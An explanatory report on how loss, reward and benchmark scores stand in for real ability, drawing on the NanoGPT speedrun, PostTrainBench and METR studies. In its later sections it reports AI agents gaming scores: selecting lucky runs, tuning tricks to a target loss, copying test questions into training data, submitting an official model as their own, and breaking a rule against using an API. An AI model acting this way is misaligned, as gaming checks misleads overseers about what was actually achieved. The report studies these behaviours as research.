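# Optimising loss, rewards and evaluation scores: how well these measures track real ability

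## What are loss, reward and evaluation score, and what does each stand for?

Loss, reward and evaluation score are the main numbers developers use to train AI systems and judge the results. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. Reward is the number a model is trained to maximise during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. An evaluation score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks. Developers want a model that understands what it reads, writes working software and helps its users. Those things are hard to measure directly, so developers optimise something measurable instead. The measurable quantity is a *proxy*, and the ability or outcome it should stand for is its *target*.

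The worry that a proxy can diverge from its target is much older than language models. It is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The worry now applies to AI research itself, because developers hand part of their experimental work to research agents, AI systems that propose, code and run experiments with little human help. These agents do best when success is a single number that a computer can check quickly. Whether a better number also means a better model depends on how closely the proxy tracks the target.

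### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into *tokens*, short strings that often match common words, and replaces each with an integer. According to Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026), the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 converts " the token" to 290 for " the" and 6602 for " token", each including its leading space. Developers fix the set of tokens before training, usually with byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm that merges strings often found next to each other into single tokens.

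*Pretraining*, the first stage of training, uses a very large body of text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The model starts with random weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. It receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program computes a loss from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next, then adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. After enough repetitions, the model is called a *base model*.

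A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

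That further training is called *post-training*. Lambert divides it into fine-tuning on example conversations (with the same next-token loss as before), training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Post-training can greatly affect measured ability. The Allen Institute for AI released two versions of its small model OLMoE Instruct, and almost all the differences between them were in post-training. The average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this kind of gain because it describes only the base model.

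### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

The usual pretraining loss is *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model has seen "I" and gives the three tokens that follow these probabilities (invented for the example):

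| Correct token | Probability | Loss in nats (−ln p) | Loss in bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| " really" | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| " like" | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.000 |
| " chocolate" | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.322 |
| Mean | | 0.7675 | 1.107 |

The same loss can be expressed in nats, using the natural logarithm, or in bits, using base 2. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6 nats, more than six times the loss for " really".

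*Perplexity* is the exponential of the mean loss in nats, here e^0.7675, or 2.15. Roughly, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000. Ranking models by loss or by perplexity always gives the same order. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

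The loss measures how well a model predicts text, while the target is something closer to understanding. The two are plausibly linked, because a model that must predict the last line of a proof, or the next line of a program, has to pick up some of what the author knew. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a stronger claim in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which the company published its own losses: other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large corpus.

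But the average gives a comma the same weight as the answer to a sum. Raschka calls log-perplexity a next-token prediction metric and "not a task-solving success metric", but finds it fascinating how well it still correlates with perceived performance. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proves a mathematical limit for compact models of the Transformer type, the design behind most language models. If such a model predicts any one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong at very low perplexity. The theorem doesn't show how often such sequences occur in ordinary text.

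### Bits per byte, and why raw losses are hard to compare

The loss is an average per token, so it depends partly on how many tokens the tokeniser cuts the text into. Suppose a tokeniser splits the last word of the chocolate sentence into " choc" and "olate". The model gives " choc" the 0.8 probability it gave the whole word before, then gives "olate" a probability of 1. It predicts the sentence exactly as well as before, but the same total loss is now averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the mean falls from 0.7675 to 0.576 nats and the perplexity from 2.15 to 1.78.

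*Bits per byte* is the common remedy. It divides the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (mean loss in nats ÷ ln 2)

The three words with their leading spaces take up 22 bytes and have a total loss of 3.32 bits, so the loss is 0.151 bits per byte with either tokeniser.

The unit has a literal meaning, because a good predictor can serve as a file compressor. Greene encoded a megabyte of English news from 2026 with two standard compression programs and with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Uncompressed text sits at 8 bits per byte. The program gzip reached 3.03 and zstd 2.47, while the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters reached 0.80, 0.66 and 0.60. (These figures leave out the storage for the models themselves, which would swamp a file of this size.)

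Bits per byte depends on the tokeniser, although many papers call it independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this using untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure should rank them equal. Their scores differ because a larger vocabulary means more bits per token but fewer tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two released tokenisers of the same size, 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte, over four times the gap between Greene's smallest and largest Qwen3 models on the news text. The 0.88 gap is between untrained models and may not stay the same size after training.

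Byte-pair encoding builds its tokens from data, so common strings become single tokens and even a uniform guess over tokens favours ordinary text. Bits per byte is therefore a good measure of how compactly a tokeniser and a model together encode a text, but not of the model alone.

*Apples to Apples* (2026) argues that bits per byte is also biased in comparisons between languages, because writing systems need different numbers of bytes per character. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Hindi character three. Comparisons between one company's models can be distorted too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A difference in loss is easiest to interpret when the tokeniser and the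 test text stay fixed, as they can in experiments on one training recipe.

### Reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output, a procedure gives it a score called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The method needs a way to score outputs, but no correct text to imitate. For language models, the reward has two main sources. A *reward model* is a second model that learns from people's choices between answers to predict, as a single number, how people would rate a new answer. A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that runs tests on the output or compares it with a known answer.

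Reward models usually learn using the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If A's reward is one point higher, that chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward measures predicted approval, while the target is an answer that really is good. People's choices are an imperfect guide to which answers are good, and the reward model predicts those choices imperfectly. Lambert calls this kind of reward "at best a proxy objective".

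*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main areas where rewards can be verified: mathematics, where software can check algebra or a formal proof; code, which can be run against tests; factual questions, which can be checked against a database; and games, which can be scored by who wins. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, prefers verifiable rewards wherever they are available. They cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time, and an answer cannot pass a test by flattery, whereas a learned reward model has flaws that the model in training can exploit. The guide also says that programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness. Verifiable and learned rewards are not entirely distinct, since, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out, the checker can itself be a model, such as one that judges whether two mathematical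 expressions are equivalent.

A verifiable reward is exact about what it checks, but that may be narrower than the target. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts lists and tests it on three of them. A program that merely stores the three sorted lists and returns the right one earns full reward but fails on any other list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says verifiable rewards go wrong only when a solution passes the check without being correct. That is a large exception, because passing tests is only a proxy for working software, and how closely the two match depends on how much the tests cover.

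### Evaluation scores and held-out data

A model can memorise its training data, so measurements on that data can overstate its ability. Researchers therefore keep some data, called *held-out data*, out of training and use it only to measure the result. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, measures bits per byte on 18,523 documents from a held-out set from the training of the open model OLMo 3, with text from Wikipedia, Reddit, books, scientific papers and code. To avoid the same problem, Greene chose news that appeared a year after the release of the Qwen3 weights.

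An *evaluation score* is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks, and developers use it both to judge finished models and to choose between ways of training them. Loss on held-out text can serve as an evaluation score, but more often the score is the share of correct answers on a benchmark. This accuracy depends partly on how answers are scored. Schaeffer and Koyejo give the example of a school science question that asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the lungs. One standard method lists four options in the prompt and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D. Another shows only the question and compares the probabilities of the full answers, such as "breathing mask" and "rubber gloves". Under either method, the model doesn't have to write anything, and its answer is marked correct if it gives the right option the highest probability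 of the four.

Loss and accuracy can give conflicting results for the same answers because loss depends on more than which option the model chooses. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct answer into three parts, which come from giving one of the listed options at all, choosing the right one, and wording it in a particular way. Accuracy depends only on the choice. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, their untrained models scored 22.95% by option letter at every vocabulary size, while their loss on those letters ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte.

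The link was also weak among trained models. When models of one design were trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers, the correlation between bits per byte and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was −0.30. This was the strongest correlation across four benchmarks, yet it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. However, the models were close in ability, and their scores varied little more than those from repeated runs of one model would. The result is a reason for caution when comparing models across tokenisers, but it doesn't show how a large fall in loss would affect scores.

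Benchmark accuracy is itself a proxy for usefulness. According to Lambert, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of chat evaluations, but these gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. The higher scores are real, but they cover less than a reader might assume.

### Three layers of optimisation

These numbers steer decisions at three layers, and it helps to keep them apart.

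During training, an algorithm makes millions of small adjustments to a model's weights, to lower the loss in pretraining and to raise the reward in reinforcement learning.

A researcher or research agent changes the training recipe, which includes the network's design, the mixture of data, the learning rate and perhaps the reward itself. They usually do this by *hill-climbing*, which means changing something, measuring a score and keeping the change if the score improved. An agent might edit a training script, run it for five minutes, measure the bits per byte on held-out text and try again. The agent is then optimising the held-out score, even though no formula adjusts the recipe.

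The research agent is a language model with its own weights, and it learned its working habits through earlier training on a loss and on rewards, many of which a program can check. If those rewards favoured code that passes tests over code that works, the agent may bring the same preference to the recipe.

One experiment can involve all three measures. For example, an agent that was rewarded in training for passing tests might rewrite a script that trains a new model to predict text, aiming to lower the new model's held-out loss. The agent's reward stands in for competent engineering. The held-out loss is the evaluation score, and it stands in for a better model. The new model's training loss stands in for an understanding of what it reads. For each measure, we can ask how far the proxy is from the target.

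## Why can automated research improve these numbers so readily?

Research agents improve a number mainly by trial and error, and most of what they try fails. They therefore do best when they can make a change, measure the result and undo the change within minutes, because they can then fail hundreds of times a week and still make progress.

Five properties make a metric easy to improve by automated search. It is a single number, so the agent can rank any two results without trading one quality off against another. Measuring it is quick and takes little compute. Repeated measurements give nearly the same answer, so the agent can tell a real gain from chance. A program does the checking, so the search can run without a person. Finally, small improvements add up, so the agent can make progress without a big idea. The held-out loss of a small model has all five properties, and verifiable rewards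 in reinforcement learning largely do too.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, uses similar conditions to choose problems for comparing agents with people. It looks for a well-defined metric, regular progress and results that take few resources to check. But it warns that each condition simplifies the problem of AI research, so results on problems that meet them all could overstate how useful agents are.

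### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

Autoresearch, a small project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is close to the simplest possible version of such a search. The agent may edit one file, train.py, which contains a small language model, its optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the training loop. A second file holds the data preparation and the evaluation code, and the agent has to leave it alone. The human writes a third, program.md, with instructions in plain English about what to explore. All the code comes to about 630 lines, so the agent can read the whole of it before it starts. Data Science Dojo sets out the loop, which runs roughly as follows:

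1. The agent reads the instructions and the training script.
2. It chooses a change and edits the script.
3. The script trains a model for five minutes and writes its output to a log.
4. The agent reads two numbers from the log: the bits per byte on held-out text and the peak memory use.
5. If the bits per byte fell, the agent saves the change in Git, a version-control program, and the new script becomes the starting point. If not, it restores the old script.
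6. The agent goes back to step 2 and continues until someone stops it.

Garry's List singles out the fixed five-minute limit as the clever part of the design. Whether the agent changes the architecture, the optimiser or the batch size, each run gets the same time and the same test. The tokeniser stays fixed too, which avoids the problem that Schaeffer and Koyejo found with comparing bits per byte across vocabularies. But the time limit means the loop selects the script that learns most in five minutes on one particular machine, which may not be the one that would learn most in a month.

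Karpathy's own run completed 700 experiments in 48 hours and found 20 genuine improvements, or one in every 35 attempts, according to an engineer writing for O'Reilly, the technical publisher. Together the 20 changes made already well-optimised code 11% faster, an average of about half a percent each. The same approach also works outside machine learning. Tobi Lütke of Shopify used it on Liquid, the company's templating software, and pages rendered 53% faster after 93 automated changes.

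The engineer also ran the loop overnight on a rented GPU. Of 40 experiments, the agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. Held-out loss improved by 5.9% and peak memory use fell from 44 to 17 gigabytes. Halving the batch size gave the largest single improvement, by fitting more updates into the five minutes. The agent also cut the model from eight layers to seven. Both changes make sense under a short time limit but may not help in a longer run.

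Experiments 30 to 38 then produced nothing worth keeping, and the engineer went through the logs to find out why. A linter, a program that tidies code, had been resetting one learning rate to 0.3 after each save, although the agent had chosen 0.5. The agent didn't detect the change because it compared the versions saved in Git and never looked at the file that ran. This wasted about four hours of experiments. Every run had finished normally and returned a plausible number, and the loop had no other check for errors.

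### How many runs does a small improvement need?

Two runs of the same training script rarely end at exactly the same loss, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary. To know whether a change helped, a researcher has to run the old and new scripts several times each and compare the averages. The standard formula for the number of runs per script is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise ÷ improvement)²

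Here "noise" is the standard deviation across repeated runs. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would wrongly show a difference one time in 20 when a change has no effect. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real improvement of the stated size four times in five.

If the improvement is as large as the noise, the formula gives 15.7, or about 16 runs of each script. Those 32 five-minute runs take two hours and 40 minutes one after another on a single machine. An improvement half that size needs four times as many runs and takes ten and a half hours. An agent can easily run either test, and more machines make both faster.

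A loop that compares single runs skips this work and makes more errors as a result. With one run of each script, an improvement of one standard deviation of the noise would look better 76% of the time, and a change that does nothing would look better 50% of the time. Keeping the best score so far adds further bias. If an agent ran an unchanged script 40 times, the best result would on average be about 2.2 standard deviations better than the script's true mean. These errors matter little when the noise is small compared with the gains, but otherwise an agent can record steady progress without having improved anything.

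Now suppose that each measurement takes an expert two weeks, as it might when judging whether a line of research is worth pursuing. If experts disagree as much as the two options differ, the same test needs 32 judgements, or 64 weeks of expert time, so an agent cannot hill-climb on it. Even between finished products, important differences can take time to notice. Lambert recalls in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with tiny differences on the headline benchmarks. People learned which one suited them by using both, partly from how the models behaved over long tasks.

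Some questions have a numerical answer that is too expensive to get. METR points out that nobody may know how well a new pretraining algorithm works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. Developers can test the idea on small models first, which costs less, but the result is a proxy for how well the algorithm works on the frontier model.

The O'Reilly engineer also tried agents on work that had no score. Fifteen reusable prompt templates needed repair, and a team of agents rewrote 13 of them in under an hour. Three of the rewrites were subtly worse than the originals. One agent removed a question to the user because nobody had documented its purpose. Another made a description so precise that the template no longer responded to the vague, misspelled requests that real users type. The engineer caught these faults only by reading the results.

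### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of people and agents working on the same metric comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants start from the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and are scored on how long training takes to reach a loss of 3.28 nats (a perplexity of about 27) on held-out web text. They must use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs but may change almost everything else.

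Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, an April 2026 note, METR sorted all the records by how obvious the idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas multiplied the speed by about 21. Some were as simple as a library upgrade, and record 12 gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released software tool. Deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

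That small factor understates how useful the deeper ideas were outside the contest. Record 3 introduced Muon, an optimiser that developers later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. New ideas also became more common as the easy gains ran out. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, which mostly applied known techniques, while a third of the later records relied on ideas that originated in the speedrun.

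By April 2026, four records had been credited jointly to an AI agent and a human. All four agents were purpose-built research systems rather than general coding assistants. Hiverge improved how the GPUs share work, Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one, and Aster made a GPU routine use memory more efficiently. Station raised the minimum learning rate and added a stage of training on short sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

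METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none rested on a newly invented idea. It didn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four cases are few and recent human records looked much the same. It also gave several reasons for caution:

- The agents' training data may have included the ideas they used, either from public code or from published papers. METR calls this contamination.
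- The record shows only successes. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much computing they used or how closely people directed the agents.
- A model of 124 million parameters is tiny. What speeds up its training may do nothing for a model with 100 billion.
- Pretraining is only one part of AI research, and it is unclear how faster progress there would combine with the rest.

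METR found contamination when it ran its own agents from an old record, number 12. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and added a technique from record 14. METR set those runs aside and started again from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds. When asked, none of the models showed any knowledge of later records.

In these new runs, reported in July 2026, METR had six models work alone for up to five days each, with 32 GPUs and a budget of up to $10,000. METR then re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had logged a series of gains, but their final scripts were no faster than the starting point because they had been selecting lucky runs. For the two latest models, the gains confirmed in the re-runs were about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is about 1.3 seconds on an 85-second run.

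METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of these two models' changes would be worth merging into the shared code. The verdicts varied a good deal, as these examples show:

| Agent | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the training schedule and give more of it to the final stage | 0.6–0.8% | Good, mergeable |
| Opus 4.8 | Run past the end of the schedule and stop when the loss hits the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
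| GPT-5.5 | Reorganise how data reaches the model | 0.4% | Good, mergeable |
| GPT-5.5 | Freeze some small groups of weights for the last 40 or so steps | 0.1–0.2% | Mergeable, but less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Freeze large layers once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |

METR treats the two rejected changes as a special case of reward hacking. The target loss is meant to ensure that every contestant trains an equally good model. One change stops training at the first check that shows a loss of 3.28. The other stops updating (freezes) the model's large layers shortly before the loss reaches the target, which saves time on each remaining step. METR notes that the ideas behind some of these changes are reasonable, and the maintainer accepted a milder form of freezing. But the agents had tuned the changes so tightly to one loss value that they would be of little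 use anywhere else.

The maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to merge. These ideas accounted for a smaller share of the speedup, about 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. The maintainer described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and the logs support this description. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 versions of its solution, largely different combinations of the same few settings. This pattern is expected when small changes are easy to test and sometimes improve the result.

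To compare the agents with people, METR estimated how much human work a 1% improvement takes. Based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates from the code, it arrived at around 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. The two contributors said that most of their time also went into ideas that failed. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person for budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 for budgets up to $2,300. Above those budgets, a person would have made more progress for the same money. These thresholds are very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work, the threshold for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the threshold rises to $14,400.

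Newer models have done much better in a related contest. The speedrun's optimiser track counts training steps instead of seconds, and contestants may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initial weights and some settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs on the AI company's idle hardware. Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human best of 2,990. The search took about 14,000 GPU-hours.

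By August the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps, and Prime Intellect set a larger group of models to work from a baseline of 3,290. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 5 closed 54%, and Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's test, closed 39%. METR's results are therefore out of date as a guide to what the best agents can do. METR's caution about contamination may apply here too, because the speedrun's records are public.

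### PostTrainBench

The speedrun concerns pretraining. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can also handle post-training, where the usual measure is a benchmark score. An agent receives a small base model, a benchmark and ten hours on one H100 GPU.

The agent gets internet access but no starter code or training data, and it must submit a trained model. Pairing four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with seven benchmarks gives 28 combinations. Agents may not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation code or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

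In the March 2026 results, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The official post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. The table compares them with the untrained base models, first with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and then with a few worked examples (few-shot):

| Benchmark | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
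|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
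| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent scored three times as high as the zero-shot base models and 5.1 points higher than the few-shot ones. All of that 5.1-point lead comes from function calling, where a model has to write a correctly formed command for another program. On the other six benchmarks taken together, ten hours of training helped slightly less than putting a few examples in the prompt. The likely reason, according to Rank and colleagues, is that base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, which simple fine-tuning fixes. They expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily this way and thought that getting to 50% would take harder methods.

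The agents' working habits are consistent with this explanation. Every agent mainly fine-tuned models on example answers, and only the Claude models ever added reinforcement learning. The agents spent most of their effort adjusting the data and settings, and wrote up to ten versions of the training script for a single task.

On a narrow target, this was sometimes enough to beat the models' own developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent brought SmolLM3 3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. The comparison favours the agent, because Google was building a general assistant while the agent was training for one test, but it does show how much an agent can raise a single score in ten hours.

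Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, still below the official models' 51.1%. Both versions came out before Prime Intellect's August comparison, so they probably understate what the newest agents can do.

Some agents also broke the rules. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) describes open-ended tasks with a single metric as ideal conditions for reward hacking, and PostTrainBench is a task of that kind. In one audit, the judge raised 23 flags for contamination across five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had the most, with 12 in 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Opus 4.6 copied test questions into its training data as supposedly synthetic examples, and in one case it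 added "_custom" to the function names but left the problems unchanged. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the whole of GPQA, repeated it ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the official post-trained model instead.

Some violations do not look deliberate. The public copy of the function-calling benchmark has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, apparently without recognising what it was. The same agent once noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API, got poor results for hours, and then used the API to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text available to the model.

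Flagged runs got the base model's score, so cheating that the judge caught lowered an agent's average. Any cheating it missed would have raised the average, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have both missed cheating and flagged runs that had none.

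## How closely does a research metric resemble a reinforcement learning reward?

An agent gets no reward for scoring well on PostTrainBench, and the result doesn't change its weights. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly argues that a model gains nothing by cheating on an evaluation. Its behaviour is therefore evidence of what earned reward during training, in environments that presumably resemble the evaluation. The resemblance is close enough that researchers can write many research tasks as reinforcement learning problems, and some now do so to train new agents.

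### Research as a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule for choosing actions. It gives each possible action a probability that depends on the current *state*. For a language model, the state is the text it has received and the action is the text it writes. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, define several research problems in these terms. One is a contest to write the fastest kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. It lines up with Karpathy's autoresearch loop like this:

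| Reinforcement learning | Autoresearch | Kernel contest |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The language model behind the agent | The language model gpt-oss-120b |
| State | The current script, the instructions and past results | The task description and an earlier kernel |
| Action | An edit to the script | Reasoning, followed by a new kernel |
| Episode | A five-minute training run | One attempt at a kernel |
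| Reward | A fall in bits per byte on held-out text | 1 ÷ running time, or 0 if the kernel fails the checks |

The episode is the part of reinforcement learning that matches research least closely. If each experiment is an episode, the agent makes hundreds of separate one-step attempts. If the whole night's work is one episode, an early edit can be worth making only because of what it allows later. Researchers have used both versions. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats each idea as a separate attempt. One model proposes a change in plain English, another writes the code, and a cluster runs it. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) links the attempts into chains, in which each new script builds on an earlier successful one.

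A research metric closely resembles a reinforcement learning reward, and they share a weakness because both are proxies. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) compares optimising a research score to minimising training loss, with the research's true quality as the held-out test. A search that ranks many candidates tends to pick ones the score overrates, much as some of METR's agents picked lucky runs. Akhbari calls this the "overfitting tax".

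### Where the two differ

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, while a research loop usually leaves it unchanged. According to *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), many systems keep the language model frozen and use the scores to pick promising candidates for the next prompt. The agent can build on what it has tried, but only through its prompt and files. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare such a model to a student who can never internalise the ideas behind an assignment. Their own system, TTT-Discover, updates the weights while it works on a single problem. *Evolving in Thought Space* proposes a compromise that takes less compute, in which only a small model is trained to suggest changes and a larger frozen model carries them out.

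Another difference is that after reinforcement learning, developers keep the policy and can throw away the programs it wrote, while after a research loop they keep the program. This makes the gains from research easier to inspect. The speedrun's maintainer could read METR's list of changes and reject the brittle ones, but nobody can go through an update to billions of weights in the same way.

Reinforcement learning and research loops also differ in what counts as success. Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward, because developers will use the trained policy many times. A research loop needs one very good result, and its failed attempts use up only time and computing.

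Si and colleagues found that the average reward can rise without the best result improving. They trained the model Qwen3-30B to propose changes to a small language model's training script, with 1 ÷ held-out loss as the reward. Over 68 rounds the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. The model increasingly proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one type of normalisation layer for another or averaging the weights from several points in training. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 by the end. They reliably earned some reward, while a crashed experiment earned none, so repeating them raised the average.

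TTT-Discover addresses this by giving the best attempts far more influence on training. It weights each attempt in proportion to e^(β × reward), where a larger β favours the top scores more strongly. Suppose the fastest known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds and earns a reward of 1. Finding one that takes 1,900 microseconds might require a breakthrough, but it would earn only 1.053. With β at 50, the new kernel gets about 14 times the weight of the old one. Using this method, gpt-oss-120b produced a kernel that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

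That result came from a run of 25,600 attempts, which cost about $500. Most research loops make far fewer attempts because each one involves training a model. Karpathy's agent made 700. Si and colleagues' 68 rounds came to about 8,700 experiments of up to 25 minutes each, and each round could use 1,024 GPUs. An agent without such resources has to learn more from each result, for instance by reading the log to see why a run failed. This difference comes from the cost of each attempt, and it shrinks when a company has idle hardware, as Prime Intellect did.

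Finally, a research agent can often read the code that scores it, whereas a policy in textbook reinforcement learning learns about the reward only by receiving it. When METR tested o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, it found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST. The rate was more than 43 times higher on another set, RE-Bench, where o3 could see the entire scoring function. Seeing the function may have made it easier to bypass and drawn the model's attention to that possibility. METR also notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that the software around the model was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visible scoring code.

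### Does training on verifiable rewards help with research?

When a model can run its code during reinforcement learning, training reinforces habits that help it pass the tests, such as reading an error message, fixing the fault and trying again. The same habits are useful in a research task with a quick numerical score.

Research metrics and reinforcement learning rewards overlap to some extent. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* observes that most reinforcement learning environments can be used directly as evaluations. METR thinks its test environments are probably more like those where models learn to get high scores than those where they learn to follow users' intentions. If so, the same training could make agents both better at scored research and more inclined to exploit the scorer.

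This account predicts that progress should have sped up most on tests that resemble recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a partial test. The research group examined four measures of progress:

- its own index of general capability
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
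- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code and a program measures its accuracy.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results and checked how well each predicted results in the following months. On the first three measures, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models (which write out their working before they answer) and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, meaning that models kept improving at the same pace as before.

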